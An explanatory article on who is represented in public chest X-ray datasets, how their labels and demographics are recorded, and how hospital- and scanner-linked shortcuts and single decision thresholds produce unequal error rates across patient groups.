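# Who is represented in public chest X-ray datasets, and how hospital source and scanner brand produce shortcut learning

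## Public chest X-ray datasets and how models are trained and tested on them

A chest X-ray is a flat picture of the lungs, heart, ribs and diaphragm, and it is the most common imaging examination in the world. Doctors use it to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, and to check that tubes and catheters are correctly placed. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to do part of this reading. Such a network needs tens of thousands of labelled images, and few research groups have their own hospital archive, so most published models start from a few collections that hospitals have released. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) names four that much of this work still relies on: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest.

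Three of the four datasets come from the United States and one from Spain, and each comes from a single hospital. Models trained on them may therefore work less well for patients who rarely appear in them, and may rely on traces that the hospital and its machines left in the image instead of signs of disease.

### Making the image

An X-ray machine sends a short burst of X-rays through the chest onto a detector. Air lets most of the rays through and appears dark, while bone, fluid and metal absorb them and appear pale. In the posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient usually stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back. In the anteroposterior (AP) view, the beam enters through the front. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in an AP image it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) warn in *PadChest*,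 the paper describing the Spanish dataset, that a model trained on few AP images may call a normal heart enlarged because of this larger shadow alone. Posture also changes how fluid around the lung looks. The fluid forms a curved edge at the bottom when the patient stands and spreads into a diffuse haze when the patient lies down.

In adults, staff use the AP view mostly for patients who are too ill to stand, often with a portable machine at the bedside, so the view roughly indicates how sick a patient is. In the Boston dataset MIMIC-CXR (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*), about 66% of images come from examinations with a PA and a side view, and 33% come from portable AP examinations.

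The two main detector technologies are computed radiography, in which a plate stores the exposure for a separate reader to scan, and digital radiography, in which the detector produces the image directly. Exposures in PadChest were higher with computed radiography, and they fell over the years, so even one hospital's archive mixes several styles of image. After the image is captured, each manufacturer's software adjusts contrast, sharpens edges and suppresses noise by its own rules. Hospitals normally archive this processed image.

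Many machines also write text into the pixels, such as which side is left, the patient's position, the time and sometimes the ward. The machine adds this text before the image reaches the archive, so nobody can recover the pixels underneath. Johnson and colleagues blacked out names and dates but kept text that a radiologist needs, such as orientation. When reviewers checked 6,900 of the images by hand, one common reason to ask for a second look was text naming a hospital location, such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2022) removed all text from their Hanoi dataset, described in *VinDr-CXR*.

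Hospitals store X-rays as DICOM files, whose header has fields for the patient, the view, the exposure and the maker of the machine. Researchers studying the machine's effect depend on what the hospital left in that header before release, which varies a lot. PadChest includes the maker's name, along with tube current and exposure time. In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022) replaced the name with a number, so that others could study bias linked to the maker without learning who it was. In *PediCXR*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) kept 25 fields, but not the maker, for a Vietnamese dataset of children also called VinDr-PCXR. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) converted the images in the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset to bitmaps of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which have no DICOM header.

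### Seven datasets

The remaining large American dataset is CheXpert, from Stanford, described in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019). Patients' race and insurance are available for only two of the seven datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) takes this information from CheXpert Plus, a later release of CheXpert, and from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records linked to MIMIC-CXR.

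| Dataset | Described by | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients | Source of labels | Age and sex | Race and insurance | Scanner brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Wang and colleagues | NIH Clinical Center, US | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Text mining of reports | Yes | No | No |
| CheXpert | Irvin and colleagues | Stanford Hospital, US | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Rules applied to reports | Yes | Yes, in CheXpert Plus | Not stated |
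| MIMIC-CXR | Johnson and colleagues | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, US | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | CheXpert rules applied to reports | Yes | Yes, in linked records | Not stated |
| PadChest | Bustos and colleagues | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | 67,625 | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest | Yes | No | Yes, by name |
| VinDr-CXR | Nguyen and colleagues | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 2018–2020 | 18,000 | No patient identifiers | Radiologists reading the images | For some images | No | Only for the set as a whole |
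| VinDr-PCXR | Pham and colleagues | Phu Tho Obstetric & Pediatric Hospital, Vietnam | 2020–2021 | 9,125 | 9,125 | Radiologists reading the images | Yes | No | No |
| BRAX | Reis and colleagues | Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein, São Paulo, Brazil | Before COVID-19 | 40,967 | 19,351 | CheXpert rules adapted to Portuguese | Yes, age in 5-year bands | No | As a code number |

Each of these datasets includes only some of the X-rays made at its source hospitals. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues selected all patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, then included all of those patients' chest X-rays from the study period, from any part of the hospital. Nguyen and colleagues started with more than 100,000 images, kept only adult PA views of acceptable quality, and drew 18,000 of those at random. Reis and colleagues removed images that had identifying text on them.

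Documentation has often come after a dataset's release. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) notes that CheXpert was released without a datasheet, the standard document describing how a dataset was created. Some of its authors later helped write one, but the original dataset does not link to it.

### Labels mined from reports

Having radiologists relabel hundreds of thousands of images would cost too much, so the builders of the large datasets extracted labels from the reports radiologists had written in routine care. Irvin and colleagues did this for CheXpert in three steps. Software first searches the report's summary section for phrases that radiologists use for each of 14 observations. Rules about sentence structure then classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Finally, the software labels an observation positive if any mention is positive,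 uncertain if there is an uncertain mention but no positive one, and blank if there is no mention. In their example, "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" makes both observations negative, "old right rib fractures" makes fracture positive, and a pattern that might be atypical infection or old scarring makes pneumonia uncertain.

Negation is the hard part of extracting labels from radiology reports. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple text search may apply "clear of" to the first item only, so Wang and colleagues wrote rules based on the sentence's grammatical structure. Errors still occur. Rafferty and colleagues reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report that the CheXpert labeller marked positive for pneumonia, although the report's conclusion is that there is no consolidation to suggest pneumonia.

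The software's accuracy also depends on where the reports come from. On 900 NIH reports that two people had annotated by hand, 89% of the pneumonia labels from Wang and colleagues' method were right. On reports from Indiana, 44% were right, though that percentage is probably based on a small number of cases.

Anyone training a model has to decide how to handle uncertain and blank labels. In CheXpert, 12.8% of training studies have an uncertain label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and only 6.8% have a positive one. Irvin and colleagues tried several ways of handling uncertain labels and found no single best one. Counting them as positive worked better than ignoring them for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and worse for consolidation, though with 200 validation studies the confidence intervals overlap. Blank labels are usually counted as negative, but some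 of them are findings that the radiologist chose not to report. Bustos and colleagues note that radiologists do not systematically mention pacemakers, old surgery or chronic changes, and that whether they do depends on the clinical question, the department that requested the X-ray and even the workload.

The two VinDr datasets avoid this problem because radiologists labelled the images, but the datasets are smaller as a result. Three radiologists read each training image in VinDr-CXR, and five agreed on the labels for each test image. In the children's dataset, one radiologist read each training image.

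### Training, thresholds and scores

Researchers split a dataset into training, validation and test sets, and keep all of a patient's images in the same set. Otherwise a model could score well on the test set by recognising patients it saw in training. VinDr-CXR has no patient identifiers, so anyone making a new split risks putting one patient's images in more than one set.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual network. A long series of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer weighs the features and adds them up into a score between 0 and 1 for each finding. Training adjusts all the weights so that the scores approach the labels. For one image and one finding, with label $y$ (1 or 0) and score $p$, the penalty is

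$$L = -[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

which is small when the score agrees with the label and large when the model is confident and wrong. Nothing in this formula refers to anatomy. Any feature that lowers the penalty on the training images will do.

A newer approach starts from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images, sometimes with their reports. Lotfinia and colleagues left such networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their features.

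To turn a model's scores into decisions, researchers must choose a threshold, normally on the validation set. Suppose a model scores nine patients for the presence of any finding. Four are ill, with scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. Five are healthy, with scores of 0.80, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. At a threshold of 0.5, the model calls three of the four ill patients positive, so its sensitivity is 75%. It also calls one of the five healthy patients positive, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. It misses the ill patient who scored 0.30, so its underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients it calls free of findings, is 25%.

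The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Here, the ill patient scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

If a second group of nine patients has scores that are all 0.10 lower, each pair of ill and healthy patients is ranked as before, so the AUROC is still 0.80. But only two of the four ill patients now reach the 0.5 threshold, so sensitivity drops to 50% and the underdiagnosis rate doubles to 50%. The AUROC alone would not show this difference between the groups. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that a gap in AUROC calls for a better model, while a gap in sensitivity can be changed by adjusting the threshold, without retraining.

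Many models have a separate output for the label "No Finding". A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the model classifies as having no finding, so the underdiagnosis rate is the label's false positive rate (FPR).

Most papers also treat the mined labels as correct in the test set, so a model can be scored as right when it repeats the labeller's mistakes. Irvin and colleagues guarded against this with a test set of 500 X-ray studies that five radiologists had labelled by consensus.

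### Confounders, shortcuts and new hospitals

Suppose the portable X-ray machine in a hospital's intensive care unit prints the ward's name in the corner of each image, and patients on that ward have pneumonia far more often than outpatients do. A network trained on that hospital's images can reduce its training loss by raising the pneumonia score whenever the name appears. The ward is a confounder because it is linked to both the image's appearance and the label. The printed name is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may fail elsewhere. Testing on other images from the same hospital will not reveal the problem, because the ward and pneumonia are linked in those images too. At a hospital whose machines print nothing, patients with pneumonia get lower scores, and some fall below the threshold for a positive result.

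Features other than printed text can also stand in for disease. Rafferty and colleagues list breathing tubes, chest drains and pacemakers. Bustos and colleagues labelled such devices in PadChest partly so that others could measure their influence, and found tubes in 10,776 studies and catheters in 6,167. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues warn that combining datasets can make the problem worse. If most of the ill patients come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, any feature that identifies the hospital also predicts the label.

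Models are usually checked with an external test, which uses images from a hospital or dataset not used in training. The patients in the external data can differ from those in the training data, most obviously in age. Half of the children in VinDr-PCXR are under two, while the median age in PadChest is 62. The prevalence of a finding, meaning the share of images or patients that have it, can also differ. In the samples that Glocker and colleagues used, 41% of CheXpert images and 25% of MIMIC-CXR images were labelled with pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Because of that difference alone, a model with 75% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both samples would be right in about 72% of its positive calls on CheXpert and 56% on MIMIC-CXR.

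Datasets can differ in the X-ray view, the detector, the manufacturer's image processing and how their builders resized the images. Their labels can also differ, both in whether they were mined or came from radiologists' own readings and in what the terms mean. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of "opacity", which has different meanings across countries and sometimes no direct translation.

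Moving from one public dataset to another usually changes several of these at once. BRAX and CheXpert use the same 14 labels and closely related software, but 71% of BRAX images are labelled "No Finding", compared with 9% of CheXpert training studies. Support devices such as tubes and pacemakers appear in 21% of BRAX images and 56% of CheXpert training studies. If a model trained on one dataset does worse on the other, the drop alone is not enough to identify the cause. Separating the causes requires holding some of them fixed. Rafferty and colleagues, for example, held the view fixed by using only PA images from all four of their datasets.

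## Counts of who is in the datasets

The mix of patients is the easiest difference to check between two chest X-ray datasets, because it requires only the spreadsheet that comes with the images. But the hospital must have recorded and released information about who its patients were, and many hospitals released only part of it.

### What the datasets record

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Demographic Reporting in Publicly Available Chest Radiograph Data Sets*, reviewed the public chest X-ray datasets available on February 1, 2021. They found 23, with between 105 and 371,858 images each. Nineteen (83%) reported patients' ages and 18 (78%) reported their sex. Only two (9%) reported race or ethnicity, and only one (4%) reported insurance status, which American researchers often use as a rough indicator of income. Seventeen datasets linked demographic information to individual images. Without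 that link, researchers can't compare a model's errors on men with its errors on women, even if the dataset's overall share of men is published.

For most of the 23 datasets, then, a researcher who has only the released files cannot check whether a model misses more disease in Black patients than in White patients. Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI pitfalls and what not to do* that some countries prohibit the collection of race and ethnicity, so the omission is not always neglect. Yi and colleagues' count is more than five years old and predates CheXpert Plus.

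Thirteen of the 23 datasets had a readily available breakdown by sex. On average, 55.2% of their subjects were male, with a range of 47.8% to 69.7%. Yi and colleagues conclude that eight of the 13 overrepresent men and five overrepresent women, which assumes that the split should be even. That is a reasonable standard for representing the general population, but the right share for people who get chest X-rays in hospital could be somewhat different and would vary by hospital.

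Documentation was much worse for datasets assembled in a hurry during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets*, Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues (2024) reviewed 192 datasets used to develop AI during the pandemic. Only 48% documented which country the patients came from, 43% reported age, and fewer than 25% included sex, gender, race or ethnicity. These percentages cover many kinds of health data, so they are not directly comparable with Yi and colleagues' figures for X-rays. Alderman and colleagues also found that some of the COVID-19 datasets contained old chest X-rays of children, without acknowledging that the images came from children or predated the pandemic.

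An earlier review limited to X-rays, *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues, 2021), found 112 COVID-19 chest X-ray datasets through a dataset search engine and 64 through published papers. It excluded datasets with too little documentation to judge who was in them, collections of individual case reports, and "remixes", which are copies or mixtures of other datasets. Of the nine datasets left, seven gave patients' sex, six gave their age and one gave their race.

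Researchers rarely used those nine. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found 201 peer-reviewed papers that used COVID-19 X-ray datasets, and only one of the nine, the worst documented, appeared in more than two of them. About 70% of the papers used collections of case reports, which doctors had published to teach each other. About a third used remixes. For X-rays of people without COVID-19, 60% of the papers used datasets from before the pandemic, most often a set of children aged one to five from Guangzhou, China. Many researchers combined these children's X-rays with those of adult COVID-19 patients from other countries, so a model could identify the COVID-19 patients by telling adults from children.

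Remixing datasets also makes the counts unreliable. The same patient can appear in several datasets, so adding up the totals overstates the number of people. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model on one dataset and validated it on another that was already part of the first.

### CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR by race, sex and age

Much of the research on race in chest X-ray models relies on the patients in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, because the other five datasets do not include patients' race. Glocker and colleagues published a detailed breakdown of the sample they used, which includes only patients recorded as White, Asian or Black. The percentages below are shares of scans.

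| | CheXpert: White | CheXpert: Asian | CheXpert: Black | MIMIC-CXR: White | MIMIC-CXR: Asian | MIMIC-CXR: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 33,338 | 6,642 | 2,904 | 32,756 | 1,881 | 8,572 |
| Scans | 99,027 | 18,830 | 9,261 | 141,865 | 7,106 | 34,236 |
| Share of all scans in the sample | 78% | 15% | 7% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Mean age | 64 | 61 | 56 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| Female | 40% | 43% | 49% | 43% | 44% | 60% |
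| Labelled "No Finding" | 8% | 9% | 10% | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Labelled with pleural effusion | 41% | 42% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 16% |

The Stanford and Boston samples have almost the same share of White patients, but the share of scans from Asian patients is nearly four times as high in Stanford's sample, and the share from Black patients is more than twice as high in Boston's.

The sample behind the shares by race leaves out about a third of each dataset. It includes 42,884 of CheXpert's 65,240 patients and 43,209 of MIMIC-CXR's 65,379. The missing third includes everyone whose recorded race was outside the sample's three groups or whose race was not recorded, and the sample has no separate category for Hispanic patients. The 78% White share for CheXpert is therefore a share of those three groups, not of everyone Stanford X-rayed. If none of the missing CheXpert patients were White, the White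 share of the whole dataset would be 51%.

Counting patients instead of scans changes the race shares little. Black patients are 6.8% of the CheXpert sample's patients and 7.3% of its scans. The choice may matter more for age and sex, since people who are ill for a long time have many X-rays. Across all three groups in Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample, the mean age is 65 and 47% of scans are of women. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) reports a mean age of 56.9 and 52.2% women for the 60,518 MIMIC-CXR patients who have a frontal image. The gap probably comes partly from counting each patient once and partly from including patients the three-group sample leaves out.

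Absolute numbers matter as well as shares, for both training and testing. Glocker and colleagues' training split has 1,751 Black patients in CheXpert and 1,110 Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR. Their MIMIC-CXR test split has 578 scans of Asian patients labelled with pleural effusion, against 11,446 of White patients. If a model had a sensitivity of 75% in both groups, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points for Asian patients and 0.8 for White patients, treating the scans as independent. The actual margins are wider because many scans come from the same person. A real difference of two or three points in the smaller group's sensitivity could easily go unnoticed.

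In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are younger on average than White patients, and a larger share of their scans are of women. The pleural effusion label appears on 16% of Black patients' scans and 27% of White patients' scans. If a model's error rates differ between the two groups, some of that difference may come from age, sex or how ill the patients were. Glocker and colleagues' breakdown does not include insurance status.

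### Where the images come from

Gichoya and colleagues describe a review of AI articles published between 2015 and 2019 in six medical disciplines. The data for imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and 34 states contributed none. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports the same 34 missing states and puts the number of studies at a modest 56. The review covered much more than chest X-rays, but two of the large American chest X-ray datasets fit the pattern, with CheXpert coming from California and MIMIC-CXR from Massachusetts. A third, ChestX-ray14, comes from the NIH's research hospital in Maryland. All three hospitals are academic or research centres, and Gichoya and colleagues note that AI models generally learn from patients at such places.

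Most of the images come from a few countries. The seven datasets described earlier have about 943,000 images in total. The three American datasets account for 76% of these, PadChest, from Spain, for 17%, the Brazilian dataset for 4%, and the two Vietnamese datasets for 3%. None of the seven comes from Africa or South Asia. The nine COVID-19 datasets that Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues judged well enough documented are similarly concentrated. Eight of them name a country, and seven of these each came from a single country (Spain, Italy, Germany or the United States). The eighth combined patients from Turkey, the United States, Canada and Brazil. Neither list is complete, and both may omit smaller collections from other places.

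The pandemic temporarily changed where imaging data came from. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, a 2021 review of COVID-19 imaging research, found that 48% of the data came from China, 12% from the United States and 11% from Italy. These figures include CT and ultrasound, and the order roughly follows which countries the virus hit first. Little of this data would help test how a model performs on ordinary pneumonia in, say, Lagos or Dhaka.

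Low- and middle-income countries are probably better represented in public chest X-ray datasets than in datasets of some other kinds of scan. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) states that nearly all public population-level imaging datasets come from high-income settings, and it cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- and middle-income countries. Public chest X-ray datasets include at least the Brazilian and Vietnamese sets.

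*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) refers to a recent wave of large public chest X-ray datasets, but adds that the vast majority of the world's chest X-rays remain in private archives. In one of its examples, a team trained a model on 341,355 examinations from 15 American hospitals and clinics. That is a much wider range of sites than in any of the seven public datasets, though all are in one country, and outsiders cannot easily check the model's performance because the images are private. Another large release from the same kind of hospital would do little to represent groups that the existing datasets leave out.

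Children are scarce in almost every dataset. Public datasets have 128 adult X-ray images for every image of a child, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*.

### Comparing a dataset with a target population

To judge whether a dataset is representative, researchers choose a target population and compare each group's share of the dataset with its share of that population. The target might be all adults in a country for a screening tool, or intensive care patients for a bedside tool. *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive* (Dulaney and Virostko, 2024) compared a large American archive of cancer scans with the country's cancer patients, a more suitable target for that archive than the general population. The comparison included only 83 of the archive's 189 studies because the others had no suitable demographic data.

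The patients who had an X-ray at a given hospital are a flawed benchmark for representation. Gichoya and colleagues report that Black, Hispanic and non-White patients are less likely to get diagnostic imaging in the emergency department. If so, a dataset that matched the hospital's imaging records exactly would still include too few of these patients relative to the people who needed an X-ray.

To summarise the comparison in one number, Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, used the Jensen-Shannon distance. It takes two lists of shares, $S$ and $T$, over the same categories $x$, and measures how far each of them is from their average $M$:

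$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(S+T), \qquad D(S\|M) = \sum_x S(x)\,\log_2 \frac{S(x)}{M(x)}$$

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(S\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(T\|M)}$$

With base-2 logarithms the result lies between 0, when the two mixes are identical, and 1, when they have no category in common.

The difference between the race mixes of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR can be measured with the Jensen-Shannon distance. In the order White, Asian, Black, the shares are 0.78, 0.15 and 0.07 in CheXpert and 0.77, 0.04 and 0.19 in MIMIC-CXR, with averages of 0.775, 0.095 and 0.13. Each share is multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the average. The results are 0.0072, 0.0988 and −0.0625 for CheXpert, which add up to about 0.044, and −0.0072, −0.0499 and 0.1040 for MIMIC-CXR, which add up to about 0.047. The mean of the two sums is 0.045, and its square root, 0.21, is the distance.

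Almost all of that distance comes from the Asian and Black shares, since the White shares nearly match. The single number doesn't show this, or which dataset has the larger share of each group. Whitney and colleagues suggest also using the participant-to-prevalence ratio, a measure from clinical trials that divides a group's share of the participants by its share of the people who have the disease. The same kind of division, with MIMIC-CXR's patients as the target, gives CheXpert ratios of 1.01 for White patients, 3.75 for Asian patients and 0.37 for Black patients. An earlier draft of their paper notes that researchers usually accept a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as adequate, and that this range seems somewhat arbitrary. The Jensen-Shannon distance has no accepted cutoff.

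Whitney and colleagues applied the distance to the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US repository of medical images that began taking in data in August 2021 to support AI research on COVID-19. By April 2023 it had images of more than 55,000 patients from nine sites. Each time a new batch arrived, the researchers compared all of the repository's patients with the 2020 US Census, and its COVID-19 patients with case counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They compared age, sex, race, ethnicity, and race and ethnicity combined.

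By age, the distance between the repository's full set of patients and the Census stayed fairly constant over time, as did the distance between its COVID-19 patients and the CDC counts. By sex, the full set was closer to the Census than the COVID-19 patients were to the CDC counts, and the difference between the two distances grew slightly as the proportion of men rose. By race, the two distances were about equal by August 2022. The repository had a substantially higher share of Black patients than either the Census or the CDC counts, whereas other datasets often have too few.

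Missing data are a serious problem for the comparisons by race and ethnicity, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. Race was missing for about 10% of the repository's patients and more than 30% of the CDC's cases, and ethnicity was missing for more than 40% of the CDC's cases. Suppose the repository and the CDC counts had the same mix of races among people whose race was known, and "not reported" counted as its own category. With race missing for 10% of one group and 30% of the other, the missing data alone would produce a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.22, as large as the distance between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. *Beyond demographic tables* (2026) proposes a partial fix for clinical trials, reporting a separate score for data completeness alongside the Jensen-Shannon distance. In simulated cohorts, the two scores captured independent aspects of data quality.

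MIDRC has a Diversity Calculator (MIDRC, 2024) that compares datasets with Census and CDC data. In its competition to rate the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays, described in *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (2025), the organisers set no demographic requirements for the training set, but chose validation and test patients whose age, sex, race and ethnicity approximated a target population. Focusing on the test set makes sense because an unrepresentative one gives a misleading score even for a good model.

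A small distance is not evidence that a model works equally well for everyone, because the distance is calculated from the spreadsheet alone. A group with its full share of the images can get worse results if its labels are less accurate or its disease is harder to see, and a small group can get good results if its X-rays look much like everyone else's. Gichoya and colleagues reject the assumption that adding more minority patients to the training data is enough to remove bias, partly because patients belong to several groups at once. A dataset can have reasonable shares of women and older people and still have very few older Black women. Whitney and colleagues examined only one such combination, race with ethnicity, and did not measure income, education or whether patients lived in cities or the countryside. Counts can identify groups to check, but finding out whether a model does worse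 for them requires running the model and comparing its errors across groups.

### Age, sex and prevalence

The mix of patients also affects how common each finding is, and a model's positive calls are less reliable where a finding is rarer, as the pleural effusion example showed earlier. Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025), in *Apples-to-Apples*, tried to measure this effect for ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. All five findings they examined are more common in CheXpert, some by a wide margin. Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) has a prevalence of 23.75% in CheXpert and 2.05% in ChestX-ray14.

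CheXpert's patients are much older than ChestX-ray14's. People aged 60 or over account for 55% of CheXpert's images and 24% of ChestX-ray14's. ChestX-ray14 has 5,241 images of children, and CheXpert has three. The same Jensen-Shannon calculation gives a distance of about 0.35 between the two datasets' age bands and about 0.02 between their shares of men and women, so any effect of adjusting for age and sex will come almost entirely from age.

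Badawy and colleagues used direct standardisation, an old method from epidemiology. They split the images into ten groups by age band and sex and calculated the prevalence of each finding in each CheXpert group. They then averaged these rates, weighting each group by its share of ChestX-ray14:

$$p_{\text{standardised}} = \sum_s p_s\, w_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the prevalence in CheXpert group $s$, and $w_s$ is that group's share of ChestX-ray14. For example, women aged 60 to 79 make up 15.1% of CheXpert's images but get a weight of 9.1%. The result estimates what CheXpert's prevalence would be if its patients had ChestX-ray14's ages and sexes. Any remaining gap in prevalence between the two datasets must have a cause other than age and sex.

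The paper's main finding is that age and sex explain roughly 25% to 40% of the gaps. But it gives two conflicting sets of standardised prevalences, one in its main comparison and another alongside its confidence intervals. The last two columns below show how much of the original gap disappears with each set.

| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | Standardised, main comparison | Standardised, with intervals | Gap explained, main comparison | Gap explained, with intervals |
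|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 4.16% | 6.12% | 5.66% | 5.69% | 23% | 22% |
| Atelectasis | 10.31% | 15.16% | 13.21% | 15.52% | 40% | −7% (gap grows) |
| Pleural effusion | 11.88% | 39.98% | 31.07% | 39.18% | 32% | 3% |
| Edema | 2.05% | 23.75% | 16.91% | 23.05% | 32% | 3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.48% | 11.93% | 9.08% | 11.09% | 30% | 9% |

These figures cannot both be right. For pleural effusion, the confidence interval runs from 39.04% to 39.32%, well above the 31.07% in the main comparison. The higher figure would imply that effusion is about as common on Stanford's X-rays of younger adults as on those of older ones. That is possible if the hospital mostly X-rays younger people when they are very ill, but the paper does not discuss this. The near-absence of children in CheXpert adds a smaller error. Boys make up 2.7% of ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert has none, so if the calculation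 counts that group as zero, it lowers the standardised prevalence of effusion by about one percentage point, whatever the effect of age.

The 25% to 40% range is therefore uncertain until someone repeats the calculation, which would not take long because Badawy and colleagues did it in a spreadsheet with public files. Even with the set of numbers that explains more of the gaps, most of each gap remains. For edema, 14.9 of the original 21.7 percentage points remain after adjustment. Badawy and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from differences in the share of patients in hospital or intensive care, the share of AP or portable images, and the software that turned reports into labels. They could not separate these causes because the public files do not record where in the hospital a patient was or which machine took the image. They also counted CheXpert's uncertain labels as negative,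 which lowers its prevalence for every finding and makes the gaps look smaller than if some of those labels were counted as positive.

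## Comparisons of error rates between patient groups

If researchers know the sex or race of the test patients, they can calculate a trained model's error rates separately for women and men, or for Black and White patients, without new images or retraining. Several research groups have done this for chest X-rays. They mostly agree that error rates differ between patient groups when one decision threshold applies to everyone, but they disagree about the cause.

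### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the comparison that most later studies have built on or disputed. They were worried about triage, where a hospital uses a model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. A patient whom the model wrongly classifies as healthy goes to the back of the queue. The researchers consider this worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a misdiagnosed patient still sees a doctor, who can correct the error.

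They trained the same network separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and then on all three together (707,626 images), using the eight labels that the datasets share. The network was DenseNet-121, a common 121-layer design that the group had used in an earlier paper, *CheXclusion*. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The AUROC, averaged over all labels, ranged from 0.805 for CheXpert to 0.859 for the combined data, close to the best published results at the time.

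The study measured underdiagnosis with the "No Finding" output, using for all patients the single threshold that gave the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of positive predictions that are correct. An image counted as "No Finding" if none of its disease labels was positive. Uncertain labels counted as negative, so an image whose only label was possible pneumonia also counted as "No Finding".

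Race and insurance data were available for only one of the three datasets, MIMIC-CXR. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured by Medicaid. These last groups are small, since all patients under 20 together account for 2.2% of MIMIC-CXR's images, or roughly 800 of the 36,421 in the test set.

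In CheXpert and in the combined data, women and younger patients again had the highest rates. *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper, describes the difference between women and men in CheXpert as slight. In ChestX-ray14, men and people over 80 had the highest rates instead. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect this is due to small numbers, since that test set has only 37 "No Finding" images from people over 80. They also point out that the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying.

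The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the models called fewer of their healthy patients ill. If the models were just noisier for these groups, both error rates should be higher. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively calling underserved patients healthy. The same pattern would appear if the models' scores for one group were all shifted slightly towards "healthy" for any reason. Much of the later dispute is about what causes the shift.

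### Objections about prevalence and labels

*Nature Medicine*, which had published the study, printed two letters criticizing it in 2022. In one, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the study could not show whether the models are fair, because the patient groups in these datasets differ in age, in how common each disease is, and possibly in how accurate the labels are.

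Differences in age and prevalence can change a model's error rates even when disease looks the same in every group. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black patients have the "No Finding" label. Among women under 40, the figures are 15%, 14% and 21%. Bernhardt and colleagues expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates when groups differ this much. Researchers can correct for such differences by resampling the data, reweighting the training or adjusting the thresholds.

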